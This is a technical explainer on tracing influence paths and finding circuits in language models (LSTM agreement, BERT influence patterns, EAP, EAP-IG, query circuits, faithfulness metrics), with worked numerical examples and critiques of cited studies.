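Take a network with four nodes: an input $x$, a unit $a$ in the first hidden layer, a unit $b$ in the second, and an output $y$. Skip connections carry numbers past a layer, so $b$ also receives $x$ directly, and $y$ also receives $a$. Suppose the derivatives are 2 from $x$ to $a$, 4 from $x$ to $b$, 0.1 from $a$ to $b$, 3 from $a$ to $y$ and 1 from $b$ to $y$. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along each path from $x$ to $y$ and adds the products.

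| Path | Product of derivatives | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| $x \to a \to y$ | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| $x \to b \to y$ | 4 × 1 | 4 |
| $x \to a \to b \to y$ | 2 × 0.1 × 1 | 0.2 |

The total influence of $x$ on $y$ is 10.2. Units $a$ and $b$ have influences on $y$ of 3.1 and 1, but the path through both accounts for only 2% of the total.

With a distribution of interest, the influence of $x$ is the sum over all paths $p$ of

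$$\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{(m\to n)\in p}\frac{\partial n}{\partial m}\right]$$

where $m\to n$ is one step of the path. The average comes after the multiplication, and this order matters. Suppose a path has two steps, with derivatives of 2 and 0 on half of the inputs and 0 and 2 on the other half. Each step has an average derivative of 1, but the path's influence is 0 on every input. Average influences for the separate units would not reveal this.

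Tracing influence along paths is difficult because there are so many of them. *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (2025) proves that, in a network of $L$ blocks with skip connections, the gradient is a sum over $2^L$ paths, because a path can go either through or around each block. A network with 12 blocks therefore has 4,096 paths.

### The main path in an LSTM

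Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, used this decomposition to find out how a model makes a verb agree with its subject. An LSTM is an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and stores information in a list of numbers called the cell state. At word $t$, it updates the cell state $c_t$ and produces an output $h_t$:

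$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde c_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde c_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the updated cell state to pass on.

The quantity of interest was the correct verb form's score minus the incorrect form's score. To isolate the effect of a noun's number, Lu and colleagues averaged the embeddings of its singular and plural forms and used the result as a neutral baseline. Applying integrated gradients between this baseline and the real noun gives each path an attribution. The attributions add up to the change in the quantity of interest caused by making the noun singular or plural.

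In every type of sentence, the same path from the subject through the two-layer model had the largest positive attribution. It ran through the first layer's candidate, cell state and output, then through the second layer's candidate into that layer's cell state, where it stayed until the verb. While the path stays in that cell state, the derivative at each new word equals the forget gate's value. If the gate is 0.95 at each of four words, for example, 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the signal remains.

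The table shows this path's share of all the positive attribution.

| Words between subject and verb | Number of paths | Share, singular subject | Share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| A phrase such as "behind the tree" | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| A phrase and an adverb | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

Even 3% is a lot for one path among 41,561, since an equal split would give each about 0.002%. But Lu and colleagues go too far in calling the other paths' overall contribution insignificant by comparison. In the longer sentences, those paths together have at least 90% of the positive attribution. Negative attributions may cancel much of it, but the shares alone don't show that.

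They then split the stretch through the second layer's cell state into 650 paths, one for each unit. Units 125 and 337 consistently had the most attribution. Earlier researchers had found the same two by switching off units in this model, which is good evidence that the path analysis identified a real feature of the model.

The influence of a noun between the subject and the verb followed a similar path. It helped the model choose the correct verb if the noun and the subject were both singular or both plural, and otherwise pushed the model towards the wrong one. To test both paths, Lu and colleagues kept some of the model's computations and fixed the rest at their average values. The table gives the resulting accuracy. Guessing would score 50%.

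| What the model kept | With a phrase | With a phrase and an adverb |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87% | 96% |
| Everything except the subject's main path | 51% | 55% |
| Everything except the other noun's main path | 93% | 99% |
| Only the subject's main path | 70% | 69% |
| Only the other noun's main path | 48% | 50% |

The subject's path is clearly necessary, but keeping only that path recovers about half of the model's advantage over guessing. Without the subject's path, the model is right 51% of the time, but it tends to follow the other noun rather than guess at random. It was right in 77% of the sentences with two singular nouns and 66% of those with two plural nouns, but in only 36% and 24% in the two cases where the nouns differed in number.

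However, this test does not isolate a single path. To remove the subject's path, Lu and colleagues fixed the candidate states at the subject, and many other paths go through the same states. Some of the fall to 51% may therefore come from disrupting those other paths.

### Influence patterns in BERT

BERT is a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once and can fill in a missing word. Its attention can move a path to a different position at any layer. With 10 tokens and 12 layers, a path can go through any of 10 positions at each of the 11 layers between the input and the final one, which gives 100 billion routes from one word to the missing word. Each step between positions can also use different attention heads.

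Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, made the problem manageable by grouping paths. Consider "The author that the guards like ___ young". The quantity of interest is $y_{\text{is}}-y_{\text{are}}$, the score for "is" minus the score for "are". A pattern $\pi$ is a sequence of nodes $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots,\pi_k$, where $\pi_1$ is the input word, $\pi_k$ is the quantity of interest, and each node can affect the next. It stands for every path that passes through those nodes in that order. Its influence is

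$$I(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{k-1}\frac{\partial \pi_{i+1}}{\partial \pi_i}\right]$$

where $D$ is the line from a baseline to the actual input. Each derivative in the product already includes all the routes between its two nodes. In the four-node network, the pattern $(x,a,y)$ has an influence of 2 × 3.1 = 6.2, which is the sum of 6 for the path that skips $b$ and 0.2 for the path that uses it. In BERT, the nodes are lists of numbers, so the derivatives are matrices.

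The shortest pattern contains only the word and the quantity of interest, and its influence is the word's total influence. Adding nodes to the pattern narrows it until it describes a single path.

### Finding a pattern one layer at a time

Lu and colleagues search for a strong pattern with guided pattern refinement. It starts from the shortest pattern and repeatedly adds the node that keeps the most influence. Suppose a word $w$ can reach the output $q$ through two positions in each of two layers, $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the first and $b_1$ and $b_2$ in the second, and the four routes have these influences:

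| | Through $b_1$ | Through $b_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through $a_1$ | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Through $a_2$ | 7 | −1 | 6 |

The search works as follows:

1. Start with $(w,q)$, which has an influence of 14.
2. Try both nodes in the first layer. $(w,a_1,q)$ has an influence of 8 and $(w,a_2,q)$ has 6, so keep $a_1$.
3. Try both nodes in the second layer. $(w,a_1,b_1,q)$ has 5 and $(w,a_1,b_2,q)$ has 3, so keep $b_1$.
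4. For a more detailed pattern, split each step into the attention heads and the skip connection. If the step from $a_1$ to $b_1$ has a derivative of 5, made up of 3.5 through one head, 0.5 through another and 1 through the skip connection, keep the first head.

For 10 tokens and 12 layers, this takes 110 comparisons before the last step, instead of 100 billion. But the search is greedy, meaning it never revises a choice, so it can miss a stronger route. In the example, it keeps a route with an influence of 5 and misses the one through $a_2$ and $b_1$, which has an influence of 7. Starting from the second layer would have found the stronger route, because $b_1$ has a total of 12 and $a_2$ contributes most of it.

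The search also keeps only one node per layer. If a word's influence splits evenly between two routes, the pattern shows one of them and omits half of the influence. It would help to report the share of the word's total influence that the final pattern keeps, which is 5 out of 14 here.

### Copying and transferring

At the more detailed level, 75.4% of the nodes in the patterns were skip connections. This is far more than random selection would produce, since each step has several attention heads but only one skip connection. A skip connection copies information forward at the same position, while an attention head can transfer it to another position. The patterns therefore suggest that information mostly stays where it is and moves between words in only a few layers.

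The percentage counts nodes, though, and doesn't measure how much influence they carry. A path might use skip connections in nine layers and attention in three, but without attention in those three layers, information about whether the subject is singular or plural wouldn't reach the verb.

There are also several routes inside a single transformer block, which has attention followed by an MLP. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) separates them by replacing both parts with linear approximations, $A$ and $M$, and expanding the result for a small change $v$:

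$$(I+M)(I+A)v=v+Av+Mv+MAv$$

The four terms are the paths through attention only, through the MLP only, through both, and through neither. The MLP can still alter information that skips attention, so an influential skip connection around attention doesn't mean that the block left the information unchanged.

Lu and colleagues use the words "that" and "not bad" to illustrate what tracing a route can add to a score for each word. In "the author that the guards like", the word "that" introduces a clause, but in other sentences it is the singular of "those". It could push the model towards "is" because the model treats it as singular, or because it passes on the number of "author". Strong influence along a route that starts at "that" would fit the first explanation, while strong influence along a route from "author" through the position of "that" would fit the second.

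Tracing paths of influence can suggest how a model that judges reviews combines the words in "not bad". If the model treats the words separately, "not" should influence the output along a path that avoids the position of "bad". If "not" changes the meaning of "bad", the path should go through that position. Such a path would be only suggestive, because in later layers the position of "bad" also contains information about other words.

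Lu and colleagues also report that the consistency of patterns between sentences indicates how well BERT performs. Patterns could therefore help find sentences that the model handles unusually, though it doesn't necessarily handle them wrongly.

### Attention weights as a rival account

Multiplying attention weights from layer to layer gives a route by which information moves from the input to the output. This is easy and takes less computation, but it leaves out a lot.

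The first problem is the skip connection, which has no attention weight. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) describes an earlier solution that assumes half of the information comes through attention and half through the skip connection. If a position gives 60% of its attention to "author" and 40% to itself, the adjusted weights are 30% and 70%. The split is not necessarily equal, however. The paper compared ways to measure the balance in 32 models of the BERT and RoBERTa families.

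Attention weights also don't show what effect the information has. They are never negative, so they can't distinguish a word that favours "is" from one that favours "are", and they stay the same whatever quantity of interest we choose. A head can give most of its attention to a word but get almost no useful information from it.

Finally, a word can affect where attention goes as well as what it carries. If $P$ is the matrix of attention weights and $V$ holds the information they combine, *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* splits a small change in the result into two parts:

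$$\delta(PV)=(\delta P)V+P(\delta V)$$

Multiplying attention weights captures only the second part, in which the weights stay fixed. Influence patterns capture both parts because they differentiate the whole computation.

### Testing the patterns

To check that the patterns matter, Lu and colleagues kept only the nodes on them and disabled the rest of the model. They did the same with nodes chosen by other scores. The table gives the accuracy on agreement across object clauses, such as "that the guards like".

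| How they chose the nodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Influence patterns, positions only | 0.96 |
| Conductance | 0.93 |
| Influence patterns, with heads and skip connections | 0.70 |
| Internal influence | 0.66 |
| Attention weights | 0.61 |

The model chooses between two verb forms, so guessing would score 0.50, and attention weights score only slightly higher. This is strong evidence against using attention weights alone to decide which parts of BERT matter for agreement.

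The advantage over conductance, which measures how much of the change in output passes through a node, is much smaller. This is to be expected if most of the effect follows one strong route, since the nodes on that route will also have high conductance. Patterns still show how the nodes connect, but on this task knowing the connections helps little in choosing the nodes.

The more detailed patterns do much worse, probably in part because a step between two positions often needs several heads together with the skip connection, and the search keeps only one of them. This weakens the 75.4% result, which describes routes that fail to reproduce most of the model's advantage over guessing.

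There is a more serious problem with gender agreement, where the model has to choose between words such as "himself" and "herself". BERT scores 0.73 but the reduced model scores 0.99, so, like the chainsaw expert, it isn't a faithful copy. The patterns are designed to favour the correct answer, even when BERT gets it wrong. If BERT ranks "herself" higher but "himself" is correct, the search still looks for nodes that favour "himself", and disabling the rest removes the parts that caused BERT's error.

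The same bias could have raised the 0.96 figure for agreement across clauses. A better test would direct the search at BERT's own answer, right or wrong, and then check whether the reduced model gives the same answer.

### Removing a whole path

Another way to test a path is to remove it without removing its nodes. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) does this by subtracting the first node's contribution from the second node's input, recomputing the second node, and passing only the resulting change on to the next node. All other paths keep their original values.

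Removing a path gives its real effect at each step, which a product of derivatives only estimates. Suppose a node receives 2 from the path and 3 from elsewhere, and squares the sum. Removing the path lowers the node's output from 25 to 9, so the next node receives a change of −16. The derivative at 5 is 10, and multiplying it by the input change of −2 gives an estimate of −20.

Chen, Yang and colleagues give a similar reason for studying chains of components: removing components one at a time loses the causal dependence between them.

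Brunello and colleagues also have too many paths to test, so they start at the output, extend each path backwards and drop any path whose effect falls below a threshold. Unlike guided refinement, this keeps more than one path, but it can still miss a strong path if its later part looks weak on its own.

A test of the method on GPT-2 small used the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name. The method recovered 97.5% of the components in a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, but only 47.6% of the connections. This suggests that finding which components matter is much easier than finding how they connect, even in a small and well-studied model.

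One version replaced each path's signal with one from a contrasting prompt. Its benchmark score on this model was 2.24, close to the best result of 2.30 (higher is better). On Qwen2.5, which has more layers, it scored only 0.35, compared with 1.63 for the best method and 0.28 for a random choice. Brunello and colleagues suspect the search found too few connections for a model of that size.

### Routes that change during training

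In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) returned to singular and plural verbs with Pythia-1b, a 16-layer language model with public copies from many stages of training. They used pairs such as "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are".

To find the route by which a neuron affects the verb, the researchers changed the neuron's activation and measured the effect. Then they repeated the change while holding fixed what one attention head received from the neuron's position. If the effect falls from 10 to 3, for example, 7 of the original 10 went through that head.

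Early in training, two heads in one of the last layers carried the subject's number to the verb. Later, a different head in an earlier layer took over, and most of the important neurons switched to it. The model's accuracy was 99.0% near the start of this process and 94.8% at the end of training, so its behaviour changed much less than the path it used. The main path that researchers find in one copy of a model may therefore not be the main path in another.

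In the final model, Yao and colleagues narrowed the main route to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons process the subject's number, the head carries it to the position before the verb, and the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb. Setting all these units to their average activations reduced the model's preference for the correct verb by 78%. Replacing their activations with those from the sentence with the other subject moved the preference 83% of the way to its value for that sentence. On sentences from Wikipedia, the figures were 73% and 82%.

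This is better evidence for a route than accuracy alone, because the second test checks whether the units carry the subject's number in both directions. But Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand and don't claim the circuit is complete. Another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.

The result also depends on what counts as a node. When Arora and colleagues studied agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from the activations of individual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the entries of the MLP's output, each of which mixes contributions from many neurons. A path that seems to involve many nodes at one level of detail can therefore involve far fewer at another.

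## Finding the part of a language model behind a single answer

Most circuits describe how a model handles a whole task, because researchers average scores over many prompts. Explaining why a model gave one particular answer requires a circuit for that prompt alone. The same tools apply to a single prompt but work much less well.

### Swapping one connection

Circuit researchers usually treat a language model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects each node to every later node that receives its output. Each node's input is the sum of all earlier nodes' outputs, so even a small model has many edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491, and the billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has 386,713.

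Activation patching can measure the effect of a single edge. One prompt in *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) first mentions Amy and Laura getting a snack, then ends with "Laura decided to give it to", which the model should continue with "Amy". The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt, store every node's output and compute the quantity of interest, here the logit of "Amy" minus the logit of "Laura".
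2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, in which "Nicholas" replaces the second "Laura", and store the outputs again. This version gives no reason to prefer Amy to Laura.
3. Run the original prompt again, but send the corrupted signal along one edge. If the edge goes from node $u$ to node $v$, then $v$ receives $u$'s output from the corrupted run, while the other nodes that read $u$ still receive the original signal.
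4. Record how much the quantity of interest changes.

The corrupted prompt acts as a baseline, so it helps define what we ask about the model. For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez keep the options but replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?". The edges that matter are then those that connect the question to the options. They argue that if the corrupted prompt instead changes the option labels from letters to numbers, the circuit will mostly contain edges that match labels.

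Testing each edge this way takes at least one run of the model. ACDC, an algorithm that uses activation patching to remove unimportant edges, took about five hours on a high-end graphics processor to find a circuit in GPT-2 Large for one prompt.

### Estimating every swap at once

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces these separate runs with one calculation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, derived it from a linear approximation. Let $z_u$ be the output of node $u$ on the original prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one. Let $x_v$ be the input of node $v$ on the original prompt, and $g(x_v)$ the quantity of interest as a function of that input. Since $x_v$ is a sum of earlier outputs, swapping the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes it by $z'_u-z_u$. The exact effect, and its linear approximation, are

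$$g(x_v+z'_u-z_u)-g(x_v)\;\approx\;(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\nabla_{x_v}g(x_v)$$

The gradient on the right is the internal influence of node $v$'s input, with a single prompt as the distribution of interest. EAP is therefore an influence multiplied by a difference in activation. Like attribution patching for units, it needs only three passes through the model. It took less than 10 seconds on the problem that took ACDC five hours.

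The estimates can be poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with exact effects in a small model that completes documentation for Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were typically about twice as large. For the worst outliers, the effect levelled off as the signal moved from its original value to its corrupted one, so the slope at the start overstated the total change. But building a circuit only requires ranking the important edges near the top, and on two of the three tasks EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had worked out by hand.

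An estimate can also be too small, because the gradient may be zero at the original prompt. Suppose $g=\min(x_v,2)$ and a single edge supplies all of $x_v$. On the original prompt $x_v$ is 3, and on the corrupted one it is 0. Swapping the edge lowers $g$ from 2 to 0, but the gradient at $x_v=3$ is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this by borrowing from integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts. With $e$ and $e'$ as the token embeddings of the original and corrupted prompts, the score of the edge is

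$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_v}g\Big|_{\,e'+\frac{k}{m}(e-e')}$$

If $x_v$ rises steadily across five blends in the example, its values are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 for the first three and 0 for the last two, so its average is 0.6 and the score is −3 × 0.6 = −1.8, close to the true effect of −2. This is the IG-inputs score applied to edges. Hanna and colleagues found that five blends were enough, so the method needs little extra computation.

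Averaging over blends also lets researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far all of the model's output probabilities have moved from their original values. On the original prompt it is 0, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also 0 and plain EAP would give every edge a score of 0. EAP-IG avoids this because the gradient isn't zero on the blended prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds that KL divergence is attractive because researchers usually judge the finished circuit by it too. Using the same measure for both should improve the circuit's result, but it also makes the test less independent of the method.

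RelP, short for relevance patching, is as fast as EAP, and its simplified gradient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared the method's node scores with the effects measured by exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Amy and Laura. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. This was an extreme case, but RelP also did better on the other models they tested, which had up to 7 billion parameters.

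In Li and Subramani's comparison, switching between RelP and EAP-IG changed the circuit more than switching tasks did. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks that the two methods found for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. The fact that one method selected a component is therefore weak evidence that the task depends on it.

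### Measuring a task circuit's faithfulness

To test a finished circuit, researchers run the model on the original prompts, keep the original signals on the circuit's edges, and send the corrupted signals along all the others. If $L$ is the quantity of interest, the usual faithfulness score is

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{L(\text{circuit})-L(\text{corrupted})}{L(\text{full model})-L(\text{corrupted})}$$

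If the quantity is 4 for the full model, 0 on the corrupted prompts and 3 for the circuit, the score is 0.75.

Hanna and colleagues used this score on six tasks in GPT-2 small, and EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered nothing until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the edge from the input to the first MLP block. But on choosing between two names, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching soon exceeded 0.8.

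They also found that a circuit can share many nodes with a task's own circuit and still perform poorly on that task. They compared the circuits for a task about capital cities and one about categories, such as "diamonds, and other gems". Of all the nodes in either circuit, 58% were in both. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Counting shared nodes gives the same figure in both directions, so it can't reveal this difference.

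*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes, starting from 0.1% of the edges, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. A set of circuits with a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size would have a ratio of 1.5 and a distance of 0.5. Circuits that outperform the model, as the chainsaw expert did, can score better on the ratio but worse on the distance, so the distance is the better guide to how the model works.

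The table gives some of the distances. The first three columns are for choosing between two names, and the last is for difficult school science questions.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen2.5 0.5B, names | Llama 3.1 8B, names | Llama 3.1 8B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
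| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark. Surprisingly, exact patching did badly on Qwen2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because the method is so slow. They also note a deeper problem, which is that exact patching measures the effect of swapping one edge at a time, while a circuit test swaps thousands at once.

Later entries to the benchmark improved some of these results. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that combining several methods raised the performance ratio on GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team noticed that some edges had positive scores on some samples of a task and negative on others. Dropping these edges, which can't be identified from a single prompt, helped produce circuits that behaved more like the full model.

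### Why single prompts are harder

Wu and Barez call the circuit behind one answer a query circuit. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small with 1,000 edges, about 3% of the total. On the task of choosing between two names, query circuits recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, even though each was made for a single prompt. A circuit made for the whole task recovered about 65%.

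These figures aren't fully comparable. The 65% is a single fraction for the whole dataset, so prompts with a large difference between the original and corrupted results count for more. The other figure is the average of the fractions for each prompt. But Wu and Barez give two good reasons to expect a real gap.

One reason is noise in the gradients. Suppose an important edge has a score of 1 on every prompt, and a useless edge has a score of 3 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest. The useless edge averages 0.3, so it ranks well below the important one in the task circuit, but it ranks above it on any prompt where it scores 3.

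The other reason is that the scores treat each edge separately. As with units, an output may depend on two signals at once, so a circuit that keeps only one of them fails. A ranking doesn't show that the two edges are useful only together. Averaging over prompts doesn't fix this, but it can remove edges that score highly by chance.

Circuits for ordinary questions are even harder to find. Wu and Barez tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. On the astronomy questions, circuits from EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, or 26% of the model, to do better than randomly chosen edges. Using up to 1,000 blends instead of 20 didn't help, which suggests that the problem isn't an inaccurate average gradient.

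### Two scores for a circuit on one prompt

The usual faithfulness score also becomes erratic on single questions. Wu and Barez give three examples from MMLU's marketing questions. The quantity measured is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three incorrect ones.

| Question | Edges in the circuit | Full model | Corrupted | Circuit | Usual score | New score |
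|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On the first question, the full model slightly disfavours the correct option, while the circuit favours it. The usual score is

$$\frac{0.10-(-0.16)}{-0.04-(-0.16)}=\frac{0.26}{0.12}\approx 2.17$$

or 2.15 before rounding the inputs. A reader could take this as more than complete recovery, although the circuit leans the opposite way from the model.

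Wu and Barez replace it with normalised deviation faithfulness, or NDF:

$$\mathrm{NDF}=1-\min\left(\left|\frac{L(\text{full model})-L(\text{circuit})}{L(\text{full model})-L(\text{corrupted})}\right|,\;1\right)$$

Here the circuit differs from the model by 0.14, more than the 0.12 difference between the original and corrupted prompts. The fraction is therefore about 1.17, which the formula limits to 1, so the NDF is 0. NDF is close to the benchmark's circuit–model distance, but it applies to one circuit, limits the error to 1, and reverses the scale so that higher is better.

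This is a clear improvement because it treats overshooting as an error and keeps one strange prompt from dominating an average. But NDF still depends on the corrupted prompt. If the corrupted value had been −0.74 instead of −0.16, the same difference of 0.14 between the model and the circuit would have given an NDF of 0.8. On the second question, the model did better without the question than with it, so the meaning of a fraction of that gap is unclear.

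The lower limit of 0 also raises the average for bad circuits, because large errors score 0 instead of a negative number. On MMLU, random circuits have an average NDF of about 0.1 to 0.2, so a result of 0.6 is less impressive than it would be if they averaged 0.

A circuit with a fairly high NDF can also give a different answer from the model. For a question with two options, the quantity could be the logit of the correct option minus that of the other. If it is 0.5 for the full model, −1.5 on the corrupted prompt and −0.3 for the circuit, the NDF is 1 − 0.8/2 = 0.6, but the circuit picks the wrong option. An average NDF of 0.6 over many questions could also come from a mix of excellent circuits and useless ones.

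### Choosing the best of ten circuits

Wu and Barez noticed that when the circuit built from a prompt failed, a circuit built from a paraphrase sometimes worked on the original prompt. Their method, best-of-N sampling, exploits this:

1. Write nine paraphrases of the question. For MMLU, the language model GPT-4o wrote them.
2. Use EAP-IG to score every edge on the original question and on each paraphrase, which gives ten rankings.
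3. Take the same number of top edges from each ranking, which gives ten circuits.
4. Run all ten circuits on the original question and keep the one with the highest NDF.

Wu and Barez use "paraphrase" loosely in some of the experiments. For the task with two names, they used nine other prompts from the dataset, and for sums and products they changed the order of the numbers.

On nine MMLU subjects, circuits of 5,000 edges (1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) reached an average NDF of about 0.6. Circuits found by running EAP-IG on the original question alone needed 200,000 edges (51.7%) to do as well. Averaging the edge scores over the question and its paraphrases was no better than using the question alone, perhaps because averaging lowered the scores of edges that mattered only for the original wording.

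The same method found circuits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an average NDF of 0.4, using 5,000 of its 1.6 million edges. EAP-IG alone didn't reach that score even with 300,000. So the advantage holds in this larger model, but circuits of this size were less faithful than those in the smaller model.

The method selects the circuit with the highest NDF, and the paper then reports that NDF, whereas the plain method had only one attempt per question. Some of the plain method's disadvantage therefore comes from having no other circuits to choose from. For example, if a method produced circuits with scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, a single circuit would score 0.3 on average, but the best of ten would average about 0.55.

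As a check, Wu and Barez also took the best of ten random circuits. On the astronomy questions, the best random circuits stayed near 0.2 until they had more than 50,000 edges, so selection alone can't explain the result with 5,000 edges. The EAP-IG scores must contain information about which edges matter.

Two other checks suggest that the paraphrases are only part of the reason for the improvement. In one, Wu and Barez added random noise to the original question's scores to make nine more rankings. In the other, they randomly replaced 10% or 30% of a circuit's edges. On the astronomy questions, choosing the best of ten worked to some extent in both cases, but less well than with paraphrases. The original scores seem to produce a circuit close to a good one, and trying several variations often finds the good one.

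The reported score is correct despite the selection, because the chosen circuit does have that NDF on that question and the score isn't meant to represent other prompts. But reproducing the model's number doesn't establish that the circuit is how the model produced the answer. NDF compares a single number on a single prompt, and the errors from thousands of included and excluded edges could happen to cancel and produce a match. A stricter test would select the circuit using some paraphrases of the question and measure it on others, or change a fact in the question and check whether the circuit's answer changes with the model's.

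### Evidence that the circuits are real

To show that the method doesn't just find lucky combinations, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits for the two-name task. One was the task circuit, one came from a randomly chosen prompt, and five came from paraphrases of that prompt. Each had 500 edges, and 66 edges appeared in all seven. Seven random sets of this size would almost never share even one edge.

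Comparing with random sets is too easy a test, though, because some edges, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block, matter for almost any prompt. Circuits for other tasks are a better comparison. Hanna and colleagues found that the edges of circuits for unrelated tasks in the same model usually overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.05 to 0.15. The average overlap between query circuits and the task circuit was about 0.3. The comparison is rough because circuit sizes differ between the two studies, but it supports the idea of a core that is specific to the task.

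The result is weaker evidence about the other 434 edges in each circuit, each of which is missing from at least one of the other six circuits. The prompts also all follow one pattern. Paraphrases of an astronomy question may not share a core in the same way, and the main claim about small circuits is based on questions of that kind.

Wu and Barez also tested the model with a query circuit removed. Its NDF was low, which they take as evidence that the circuit is necessary. But the model did equally badly when they removed circuits found by the weaker methods, so this test can't show that the best-of-ten circuits are closer to the true mechanism.

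Their experiment on gender bias is more convincing, because they measured something they hadn't used to select the circuits. Given "The doctor said that", GPT-2 small is much more likely to continue with "he" than "she". They found 50 prompts on which the stereotypical pronoun was more likely by over 0.5, built ten circuits for each, and kept the 32 prompts whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8. Then they used sparse autoencoders to look for features related to gender in each prompt's best and worst circuits, and set those features to zero.

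| Circuit used to find the features | Fall in the logit difference | Fall in the probability difference |
|---|---|---|
| Best of ten | 0.810 | 0.063 |
| Worst of ten | 0.234 | 0.011 |

Part of the advantage could have come from finding more features, but the logit difference also fell more per feature for the best circuits, by an average of 0.073 compared with 0.014. So circuits with a higher NDF do seem to contain more of what drives the answer.

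The practical effect is small. The best circuits reduced the average difference in probability by only about 12% from its original value of 0.542. Comparing the best circuit with the worst also makes the best one look good. The experiment would be stronger if it included gender features from outside the circuit, which would show how much the circuit helps with finding the right features.

### Circuits made of learned features

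A query circuit shows which heads and MLP blocks matter, but not what information passes between them. Two other methods, both published in 2025, build circuits from features that people can label more easily. Sparse feature circuits, by Marks and colleagues, use the features of sparse autoencoders as nodes. Anthropic's attribution graphs use the features of cross-layer transcoders, which are networks trained to replace the model's MLP blocks. Each of these features can affect several later layers, and the method traces the connections between features for a single prompt.

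| Approach | Nodes | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query circuits | attention heads and MLP blocks | the model and a few paraphrases | the nodes have no labels |
| Sparse feature circuits | autoencoder features | trained autoencoders | features may miss or mix information |
| Attribution graphs | transcoder features | trained cross-layer transcoders | the replacement may work differently from the model |

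Attribution graphs are easier to read than query circuits. Wu and Barez acknowledge that even a few hundred edges are hard for a person to inspect, whereas Anthropic's method condenses a large graph into a small labelled one. They object that transcoders often fail to reproduce the model's activations accurately, so a graph that correctly describes the replacement can be wrong about the model. Training the replacement also takes a lot of computation, while finding and testing a query circuit for an astronomy question took about two minutes on average.

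The scoring step in finding sparse feature circuits needn't be slow. Marks and colleagues scored the features with integrated gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP instead, on subject–verb agreement in a model with 70 million parameters, and found comparably faithful circuits with less computation.

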